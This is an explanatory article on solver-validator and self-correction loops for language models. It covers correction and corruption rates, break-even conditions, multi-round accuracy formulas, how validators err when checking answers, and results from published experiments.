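# Solver-Validator Loops in Language Models: When Checking and Revising Improves an Answer, and When It Fails

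## How a solver-validator loop works

A solver-validator loop is a procedure meant to improve a language model's answers. One model, the solver, answers a question. A validator, which may be a second model or the same model under a different prompt, judges the answer and usually writes a critique explaining what is wrong with it. The solver then revises the answer and the validator judges it again, until the answer passes or the loop reaches a fixed limit. One check followed by one revision is called a round. Many papers call the validator a "verifier" or a "critic", and much of the research is known as "self-correction". Researchers have tried these loops on arithmetic, program code, trivia, summaries and translation, with very uneven results.

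### One problem through the loop

Suppose a bakery packs 14 boxes with 12 rolls in each, then sells 95 rolls, and the solver has to work out how many are left. The solver writes that 14 × 12 = 158 and that 158 − 95 = 63. The validator receives the problem and this working, checks it line by line, and returns a critique saying that 14 × 12 is 140 + 28 = 168, so the first line and the final answer are wrong. The solver then receives the problem, its old answer and the critique, and writes 168 − 95 = 73. The validator checks the new working and finds no errors, so the loop ends and returns 73.

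A solver-validator loop can be run with two prompts and a little code. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a typical pair. The validator is told to check each step carefully for contradictions with the problem's conditions, then end with either "CRITIC RESULT: SOLUTION IS CORRECT" or "CRITIC RESULT: SOLUTION IS INCORRECT". The code can then read the verdict from that fixed line without interpreting the rest of the critique. The revision prompt contains the problem, the first solution and the critique, with an instruction to write a corrected solution.

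The builder also has to decide when to accept an answer. The rule can require a single approval, as in the bakery example, or something stricter, such as approval in all of 16 separate judgments. For answers that never pass, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with hand-written rules, recommends limiting the number of retries and stopping as soon as replies repeat. It also explains that the critique has to go into the prompt because, at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from a model's choice of words, the same input produces the same reply.

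### How the same loop goes wrong

Suppose the validator checks only the subtraction, finds that 158 − 95 is 63, and accepts the answer. This is a false acceptance, and it ends the loop, which returns the wrong answer as validated.

Now suppose the solver answers 73 on the first attempt, but the validator miscalculates 168 − 95 as 83 and rejects the answer. This is a false rejection. It may only add time if the solver redoes the subtraction and keeps 73. If the solver changes its answer to 83 instead, a correct answer has become wrong, and the validator may well repeat its mistake and approve it.

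The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the validator accepts, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a validator accepts all of 80 right answers and 5 of 20 wrong ones, its false acceptance rate is 25%, but only 5 of the 85 accepted answers, about 6%, are wrong. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the validator rejects. For revision, the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after a round, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after it.

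A validator can spoil a correct answer without saying anything false. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a multiple-choice test of common sense. Asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, the model correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it said that snakes also live in forests. When told to improve the answer on that basis, it switched to "tropical forest". The critique was true but irrelevant to a question about tall grass. When the second prompt instead asked only whether the response was the most appropriate one, the model kept "field". Liu and colleagues attribute the switch to the words "find problems" and "improve", which hint that something must be wrong.

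### Who does the checking

The simplest arrangement uses one model as both solver and validator. This is called self-refinement when the model has no outside information to draw on. The two roles may share the same weaknesses, so a model that wrote 158 for 14 × 12 can miss the error when it checks its work.

A second model may miss different errors from the first. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most early experiments with more than one model either had a small, specially trained model criticise a large one or had several models of similar ability debate each other. The gain depends on whether the second model catches what the first one misses, which a builder has to measure.

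The remaining arrangement uses an external check, a tool that provides evidence other than a language model's opinion, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, or a rule-based program. A calculator would be enough for the bakery problem. The external check can replace the validator, or the validator can use the check's output to write a critique.

External checks can also accept wrong answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) describes a setup in which a program tests the model's answers on tasks such as finding a word's lemma, or dictionary form. If an answer fails, the program can explain why and request another from a restricted list of candidates. But a lemma can be in the dictionary and still be wrong for the sentence. "Saw" can be a tool or the past tense of "see", so its lemma is either "saw" or "see", and a dictionary lookup will accept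 both. Similarly, the calculator can confirm that 168 + 95 = 263, but it can't check whether addition is the right operation for rolls the bakery sold.

### Resampling and majority voting

A loop should be compared with simpler methods that use the same amount of computation. One is resampling, which draws a fresh answer from the solver instead of revising the old one, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Resampling still needs a way to pick among the candidates, either an external check or a validator that ranks them.

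Majority voting uses no validator. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as "self-consistency" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model answers the same question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the code then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With 40 answers per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

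Voting can recover the correct answer even when the solver is usually wrong, as long as the wrong answers scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a model that is right on 30% of its attempts. In the bakery problem, if 73 comes up 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, forty attempts give about 12 votes for 73 and about 4 for each wrong answer. But if half of all attempts make the same mistake, 14 × 12 = 158, then 63 gets about 20 votes and 73 still gets about 12. More samples make 63 more likely to win, because the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

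Voting also needs answers that code can compare, such as a number or a letter. Two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match line for line, so code can't simply count matching answers, but a validator can still try to check each proof.

Where both methods apply, the choice between them depends a good deal on how much compute each uses. The bakery run used four model calls to produce an answer, check it, revise it and check the revision. Four calls could also produce four independent answers to put to a vote. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This is called an equal-compute comparison. A loop that beats only the solver's first answer may have done so just because it used more tokens.

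### Why checking looked easier than solving

The hope behind the loop is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it is in Sudoku. Filling the grid takes search and backtracking, while checking a filled grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. For grids of arbitrary size, solving is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids running times that grow extremely fast with the size of the grid, while the time for checking grows only modestly. If checking were also easier than solving for language models, a model could catch mistakes from its first pass on a second.

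Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this on 288 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 models wrote 128 answers to each puzzle, then each model judged its own answers and kept those it rated well. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, 8.8% of all answers were correct, compared with about 26% of those it kept. The models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed no improvement. These smaller models could not check the grids without making mistakes, even though checking may be easy in theory. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but very few checked Sudokus.

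For factual questions, checking an answer is not easier than producing it, even in theory. A model asked who wrote a certain song either can recall the name or cannot, and there are no intermediate steps to check. A validator that cannot recall the songwriter has nothing to compare the answer with. As this reasoning predicts, Song and colleagues found little benefit from filtering on 3,610 trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models reached up to 41% accuracy, and filtering by their own judgment improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size.

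More recent work shows that "the same knowledge" is a little too strong. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 on basketball scores from around 2013. The model was right half the time when asked for the score outright. When shown a score, it accepted the true one in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%. People, similarly, can often pick a name from a list when they cannot recall it. Eight open models that were taught invented facts consistently learned to recognize them before they could recall them. Recognition is better than recall for facts that the training data cover thinly. Both are good for well-covered facts, and both are often poor for facts that hardly anyone writes about, such as winning lottery numbers.

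Those percentages may not apply to a loop, because the experimenters supplied the false scores, whereas a loop's wrong answers come from the solver. A model checking its own work therefore has to catch mistakes it was inclined to make. Davidson and colleagues also found that when a fact changed and the models were trained further on the new answer, they gave the new answer when asked but, as validators, still approved the old one as well.

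A validator does not have to be excellent to be useful. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that a model which checks each step of its reasoning and redoes the steps it rejects becomes more accurate as long as its checking errors stay within certain bounds, which a weak validator can satisfy. The paper's experiments used tiny models built for the purpose, so they illustrate the theorem but do not establish that any given commercial model stays within those bounds.

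### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

The best-known early loop is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. A single model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, with no extra training. The tasks included mathematics, code, dialogue and writing sentences that include required words. Madaan and colleagues reported that the loop beat direct answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 5 to 40 percentage points and improved code from Codex, an OpenAI programming model, by up to 13 points.

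Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision without outside information tended to make reasoning answers worse. Liu and colleagues replied that biased prompts and random sampling had caused the decline. When they used neutral prompts at temperature zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a common-sense test rose from 75.92% to 76.49% at best, a gain of about seven questions in 1,221. In another variant, where the first answer came without reasoning and the validator gave its verdict before its reasons, accuracy fell by about as much. These results are weak evidence for self-refinement, because even if the ability exists, someone building a system would hardly notice it.

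Kamoi and colleagues then reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and traced much of the disagreement to experimental design. Some loops used the known correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept them from changing answers that were already right but is impossible in real use. Others started from needlessly poor first answers. In Self-Refine, for example, the first prompt for some tasks contained unsuitable instructions or even wrong examples, while the later prompts were sound, so part of the reported gain came from fixing problems the first prompt had caused.

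Excluding such cases, the survey found no convincing success on general tasks when models had only their own prompted feedback. A few tasks were exceptions because their answers can be split into parts that are easy to check. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check its list name by name. Loops also worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as from a code interpreter, or had large-scale training in self-correction. The survey identified the critique as the bottleneck, since models could generally fix an error once they had dependable feedback about it. Kamoi told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that the published success stories often involved tasks with an obvious answer, where a mistake was easy to see. It remained unclear whether loops beat voting when both use the same amount of computation,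 because too few studies had made that comparison.

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to write long working before they answer, and these models re-examine their results within a single reply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *First Try Matters*, using eight such models and five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a model reached an answer but kept writing. More than 90% of these rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recheck more effectively. Still, in a loop built around a reasoning model, the easier mistakes are probably gone before the validator checks the answer, and the model has already had a chance to catch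 the errors that remain.

Explicit loops are also used in competition mathematics. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), the solver revises its draft until one critic has no objection to the strategy and another finds no gap in the proof, or until it reaches the limit of three rounds.

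## Measuring whether a round of revision helps

A round of revision corrects some wrong answers and changes some right ones to wrong, so accuracy rises only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Suppose a solver gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. One round corrects 80 of the 400 wrong answers, a correction rate of 20%, and makes 12 of the 600 right answers wrong, a corruption rate of 2%. The solver ends with 668 right answers, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.8%.

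Suppose the same two rates apply to a solver that starts with 950 right answers out of 1,000. The round corrects 10 of the 50 wrong answers but makes 19 of the 950 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.1%.

### The break-even condition

Call the starting accuracy p, the correction rate c and the corruption rate g. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the round corrects a fraction c of them. Right answers make up a share p, and the round spoils a fraction g of them. Therefore:

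new accuracy − p = (1 − p)c − pg

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any set of answers that someone has marked before and after the round. The round helps only if the corrections outnumber the corruptions, which means:

c > g × p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so if the corruption rate is 2%, the correction rate has to exceed 6% at 75% accuracy and 38% at 95% for revision to help. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because there are too few wrong answers to correct.

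Both rates depend on the checking as well as the revising. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates the two for loops that revise only when the model's confidence is low, and the same split works for a validator's verdict. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the validator rejects, times the share of those that the solver repairs. The corruption rate is the false rejection rate, times the share of falsely rejected answers that the solver makes wrong. If the validator rejects half of the wrong answers and the solver repairs 40% of those, the correction rate is 20%, as in the example. If the validator rejects 10% of the correct answers and the solver makes a fifth of those wrong, the corruption rate is 2%, also as in the example. At 95% accuracy, halving the false rejection rate would turn the loss into a tiny gain, with 10 corrections against 9.5 corruptions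 per 1,000 questions.

Rates of this size do occur. *AMTFV* (2026), which presents a method for checking mathematics with tools, reports a correction rate of 18.4% and a corruption rate of 2.8%. The corresponding rates were 9.4% and 3.7% for one rival method, and 12.2% and 4.2% for another. Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives a break-even accuracy of c/(c + g), which is 87% for AMTFV and 72% and 74% for its rivals. If these rates stayed the same for a solver that was already right 90% of the time, any of the three methods would lower its accuracy.

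These rates may not carry over to a better solver, because its remaining errors are different. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their own errors as a stronger model did. It suggests this is because the stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. If so, the 20% correction rate in the example above is probably too high for the solver at 95%.

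### What happens over many rounds

If the correction rate c and the corruption rate g stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point c/(c + g). It rises when it is below that point, because corrections outnumber corruptions, and falls when it is above. With c at 20% and g at 2%, the limit is 0.20/0.22, or about 91%. Each round closes a fraction c + g of the remaining gap, which is 22% in this example.

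| Rounds | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 72.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off at its limit. With 909 of 1,000 answers right, each further round corrects about 18 wrong answers and makes about 18 right ones wrong. A builder who watches only accuracy would think the loop was stable, but a user might get a different answer to the same question after round 11 than after round 10.

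Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve and tested it. Writing L for the limit c/(c + g), their formula is:

accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − c − g)^t × (L − p)

Yang and colleagues call c the "critique score" and 1 − g the "confidence level". The formula needs only numbers measured in a single round. They measured one round, predicted accuracy in the next few, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and the plotted curves for predicted and actual accuracy lie close together. They also gave Llama3-8B a mix of right and wrong first answers so that it started at accuracies from 0% to 100%, and it ended at about the same accuracy each time. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt lowered the limit that accuracy approaches on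 grade-school mathematics to below the starting accuracy, so the model got worse with each round.

The formula assumes constant rates, but there is little direct evidence for this. Yang and colleagues plotted the two rates round by round for one model, Llama3-8B, and found that they barely changed. Their solver saw only its latest answer in each round. A loop that puts the whole history of answers and critiques into the prompt gives the solver different information each time, so there is reason to expect the rates to change.

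The average correction rate could fall even if the chance of correcting the answer to any particular question never changed. Suppose that of 400 wrong answers, 200 are to questions where a round succeeds 40% of the time and 200 are to questions the solver can never get right. The first round corrects 80 of 400, or 20%. That leaves 320 wrong answers, of which only 120 are correctable, and the second round corrects 48 of them, or 15% of the 320. The third corrects about 29 of 272, or 11%. With no corruption, the formula would predict that the solver eventually gets all 1,000 questions right, but the solver can never get more than 800 right.

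Similarly, in program repair, *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery from a failed first program depended overwhelmingly on the task. A solver that returns the same wrong answer round after round also breaks the assumption of constant rates. The corruption rate can change too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models got worse at checking their own work over repeated rounds and ended up making correct answers wrong. Constant rates are therefore reasonable for predicting the next round or two, but the limit they imply is a rough guide at best.

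### GPT-4's eight lost answers

A 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues made researchers take corruption seriously. Their three-step prompt asked the model to answer a question, review its answer and report problems, then answer again using the review. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense), and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, while GPT-4 answered the same 100 HotpotQA questions and a random sample of 200 from each of the other two sets. Each model revised its answers for at most two rounds.

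Earlier papers had reported large gains on these tests by using the known correct answers, or labels, to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without labels.

| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
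| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

When a loop uses the correct labels to decide which answers to revise, the corruption rate is zero, so even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the untried options would fix half of them within two rounds, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The loop with labels reached 89.7%.

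Much of GPT-3.5's drop to 38.1% came from its prompt, which had the same "find problems" wording as in the snake example. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on two further models. With the gentlest, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question in 200. With a prompt that described the answer as "either correct or incorrect", Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. Better wording reduced the loss in accuracy, but none of the prompts raised accuracy.

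Two other comparisons in the same paper cast doubt on earlier reported gains. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. On a sentence-writing task from Self-Refine, the loop had raised coverage of the required words from 44% to 67%, but a first prompt that explicitly asked for all the words reached 81.8% without revision. Adding the loop to that prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

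GPT-4's result on GSM8K amounts to 191 right answers out of 200 before revision and 183 after one round. Reitich calculated how many corrections and corruptions are consistent with those totals. GPT-4 must have corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it corrected between zero and nine and corrupted between eight and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

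The run with labels is more informative, because the loop never revised a right answer. GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195 correct answers, so it must have corrected four of its nine wrong answers. It may have corrected a different number in the run without labels, because the run with labels could take two rounds, and both runs sampled at a temperature of 1, so the same prompt could have produced different revisions. GPT-4 spoiled 12 answers in the run without labels only if it also corrected four there.

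### The same models with their roles swapped

Reitich's own experiments kept the paired outcomes. In one, a helper model wrote out a solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems, and a second model solved the problem again with that solution in its prompt. This setup is simpler than a full loop because it has no critique step, but the outcomes are counted the same way.

When Mistral helped Llama 3.2, accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27%). When Llama helped Mistral, accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers (80%) and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones (6%). The correction and corruption rates depend on which model helps which, so a builder can't measure them for one model and reuse them with a different partner.

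The gain of 51 points is less impressive because using Llama alone would have achieved most of it. Llama got 419 of the 500 problems right by itself, and Mistral with Llama's help got 426.

Reitich then tested whether rates measured on one set of problems predict the result on another. Each of three separately generated sets had 100 problems at each of five depths, where depth is the number of nested operations. Reitich estimated the rates for Llama helping Mistral on two sets and predicted accuracy on the third. With equal numbers of problems at each depth, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, about the same as predictions from separate rates for each depth.

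The single pair of overall rates did much worse when the mix of depths changed. On test sets with only one depth, its average error rose to 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the depth-specific rates. The overall rates were too high for some depths and too low for others, and these errors had cancelled out in the even mix. A loop tuned on a balanced benchmark faces the same problem if its users mostly send hard questions.

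Real questions aren't labeled by depth. On GSM8K, Reitich tried six substitutes, including question length and sentence count, but they separated the problems only weakly. Grouping by type of request, such as refunds or tax questions, may be more useful for a builder who already knows the types, but it would still take enough wrong answers of each type to estimate a correction rate.

### Results with newer models

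Results were also mixed for models other than GPT-4. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) ran one round of self-refinement on 29 downloadable models. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

The paired counts show that a small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1.1 points after revision, but it corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected fewer answers on the same questions, 96, but gained 1.7 points because it spoiled only 40.

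Zhang also tested five revision prompts on 11 models, starting from the same first answers to BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, with the neutral prompt lowering it least. The more forceful prompts added more corruptions than corrections. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) had already found that prompts and examples that made models better at keeping right answers could make them worse at fixing wrong ones, and vice versa. Tuning a prompt on the correction rate alone can therefore lower the loop's overall accuracy.

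In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps. Repeated self-refinement raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Liu and Meng use the same break-even condition and report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% cleanly separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

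That threshold should not be treated as a general rule. At 95% initial accuracy, a loop with a corruption rate of 0.5% needs a correction rate of 9.5% to break even, which it might well not reach. At 60%, it needs only 0.75%, so a loop could have a much higher corruption rate and still improve accuracy. The clear separation at 0.5% probably reflects how accurate these seven models already were on these tests.

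Liu and Meng then tried a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, the corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. The loss must have built up over several rounds, since a 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most two points per round. With corruption at 0%, a gain of only 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini was correcting almost nothing. The builder could get nearly the same accuracy with fewer tokens by returning the first answer.

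Correction methods do better in broader comparisons. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark that also includes models trained to correct themselves, found that correction improved performance on complex reasoning. The gains were limited for reasoning models, and a plain prompt to think step by step was competitive in accuracy and efficiency.

### Measuring a loop before using it

The log should have one row per question, with the first answer, the returned answer and whether each is right under the same marking rule. Counting the four combinations of right and wrong gives both rates. Recording the question's type and the validator's verdict also helps the builder tell a poor validator from a poor reviser. To compare two prompts, the builder should run both on the same saved first answers.

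The log should also record whether the marking program could read each answer. These programs usually count an unreadable answer as wrong, so a solver that ran out of tokens on its first attempt and finished on its second appears to have corrected itself. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from real changes of answer in models from 0.8 to 550 billion parameters. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real changes of answer did. In five tests with two very large models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, but the net change was zero among questions where both answers were readable.

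This may explain part of the largest GSM8K gain in Zhang's study. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0%, and 17.4% is a very low first score for that model on grade-school problems. An unchanged score can also mislead. OLMo-3-7B got 533 problems right both before and after revision because the code kept the first answer in 1,301 of 1,319 cases. In 432 of those cases, it kept the answer by default, without an explicit verdict.

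The sample needs enough wrong answers to measure the correction rate and enough right answers to measure the corruption rate. To estimate a correction rate near 20% to within 10 points with 95% confidence, a builder needs about 62 wrong answers. That takes about 155 questions if the solver is right 60% of the time, but about 1,240 if it is right 95% of the time. Estimating a corruption rate near 2% to within one point takes about 750 right answers. To show that the rate is below Liu and Meng's 0.5%, the loop would have to revise about 600 right answers without making any of them wrong.

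If the aim is only to find out whether accuracy goes up or down, let a be the share of all questions that the round corrects and b the share that it spoils. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

7.85 × (a + b)/(a − b)²

For the rise from 60% to 66.8%, a is 0.08 and b is 0.012, which gives about 156 questions. For the fall from 95% to 94.1%, a is 0.01 and b is 0.019, which gives about 2,800. A sample of 200, as in many of these experiments, would usually miss the fall. A small pilot run can give first estimates of a and b. If the builder tries several prompts and keeps the best, the final measurement should use fresh questions, because luck has usually raised the best prompt's score a little.

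The right significance test is a paired one, such as McNemar's. It counts only the questions whose result changed and measures how likely coin tosses would be to split them at least as unevenly. In Reitich's data on code, Llama 3.2 revised 357 Python programs that already passed their tests, once on its own and once with extra material written by Mistral. It broke 28 programs on its own and 100 with the extra material. Eighty-three programs broke only with Mistral's material and 11 only without it, a split so uneven that a fair coin would produce it less than once in a trillion tries. By contrast, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31 in Zhang's GSM8K test. Coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 69% of the time, so the small drop in accuracy is no evidence of harm.

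The published totals are not enough to tell whether GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 correct answers was more than chance, because they don't show how many answers it spoiled and how many it corrected. If it spoiled eight and corrected none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.8% of the time. If it spoiled 17 and corrected nine, the figure would be 17%, and the same eight-answer drop would not be statistically significant.

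## Choosing and testing the validator

A validator that answers "correct" or "incorrect" is a classifier, like a medical test. We can describe its performance by the share of right answers it passes and the share of wrong answers it passes. How much to trust an answer that passes depends on both shares and on how often the solver is right.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a validator passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the solver gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The validator passes 540 of the 600 right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 660 accepted answers, 540 (82%) are right.

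Now suppose the questions are much harder and the solver gets only 50 of 1,000 right. The same validator accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 285 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 330 accepted answers, or 14%, are right. The validator's error rates have not changed, but there are many more wrong answers for it to accept.

Call the solver's accuracy p, the share of right answers that pass t, and the false acceptance rate f. Then:

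share of accepted answers that are right = pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

Subtracting p from this share gives the validator gain, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) introduced as "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* The gain is 22 percentage points for the solver at 60% and 9 points for the solver at 5%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, because an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 3 for this validator. If the solver is 60% accurate, the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 9 to 2, or 82%. If it is 5% accurate, they rise from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, or 14%. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at 5% accuracy, an approval would have to multiply the odds by 171. A validator that still passed 90% of right answers could pass only about one in 190 wrong answers.

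*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses this ratio to show that approval is weak evidence when the validator shares the solver's blind spots. If a validator passes 99% of the solver's wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If the solver is right 60% of the time, only about 60% of the approved answers are correct.

### Why accuracy misleads

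A validator's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. Here is the same validator with four different solvers:

| Solver's accuracy | Validator's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Validator gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 14% | 9 points |
| 30% | 76% | 56% | 26 points |
| 60% | 82% | 82% | 22 points |
| 95% | 89% | 98% | 3 points |

The validator is most accurate when the solver is right 95% of the time, which is also when it helps least. A program that approved every answer would be 95% accurate in this case without improving any of them.

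Two validators can also have the same accuracy with the same solver but differ in how often the answers they accept are right. Suppose a strict validator passes 75% of right answers and 7.5% of wrong ones. If the solver gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, the lenient validator above rejects 60 right answers and accepts 120 wrong ones, while the strict one rejects 150 right answers and accepts 30 wrong ones. Each makes 180 mistakes, so both are 82% accurate. But 94% of the answers the strict validator accepts are right, compared with 82% for the lenient one.

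The strict validator can be the worse choice in a loop that revises, because the solver may spoil right answers that the validator rejects. Assume again that the solver repairs 40% of the wrong answers sent back to it and spoils 20% of the right ones. If 60% of the initial answers are right, a round adds a net 118 right answers per 1,000 with the strict validator and 100 with the lenient one. If 95% are right, the round loses a net 29 per 1,000 with the strict validator and 5 with the lenient one.

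Lu and colleagues tested whether validator gain, measured in a single pass, predicts how much a solver improves when it keeps drawing fresh answers until the validator accepts one. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as validators, allowed up to ten attempts per question, and kept the last attempt if the validator accepted none. Pairs with a larger validator gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

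The gain is an upper limit on that improvement, which can be much smaller when some questions are harder than others. In the extreme case, the solver always gets 600 of the questions right and the other 400 wrong. After one pass of the lenient validator, 82% of accepted answers are still right. But if the loop resamples until every question has an accepted answer, it ends with wrong answers to all 400 of those questions. Final accuracy is then 60%, the same as with no validator, so the loop benefits only if it can give up on a question.

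### The same model, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues' main experiment covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines. Of these, 21 had gone through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and, in some cases, to reason at length. The other 16 were base models without it. The nine benchmarks were:

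- GSM8K and AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students
- CommonSenseQA
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two collections of exam questions, one in science and engineering and one in social science
- Sudoku, logic formulas and matrix multiplication

The validator was prompted to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer. It had to judge whether the answer was accurate, soundly reasoned and fully addressed the question, and to give its reasoning before its verdict. All the validators were general-purpose models, not models trained to check answers.

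On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate validators overall. But these stronger solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Larger models rejected fewer right answers, but the rate at which models accepted wrong ones changed erratically with size and often rose.

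The gains are not quite comparable because some solvers have more room to improve than others. A strong model checking itself has little room to improve as a solver, while the other families it checks include models as small as the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which have plenty. In the table above, this difference alone reduces the gain from 22 points to 3. The false acceptance rates are better evidence because they count only wrong answers, although a strong solver's wrong answers may be harder to recognize.

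Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the similarity over all the problems. Across 24 pairs within families and 108 pairs between families, validators accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Between families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on how probable the validator found the solver's text, showed the same pattern. The prompt did not tell a model when it was checking its own work, so the likely cause is that a model judges a mistake plausible when it would make the same kind itself.

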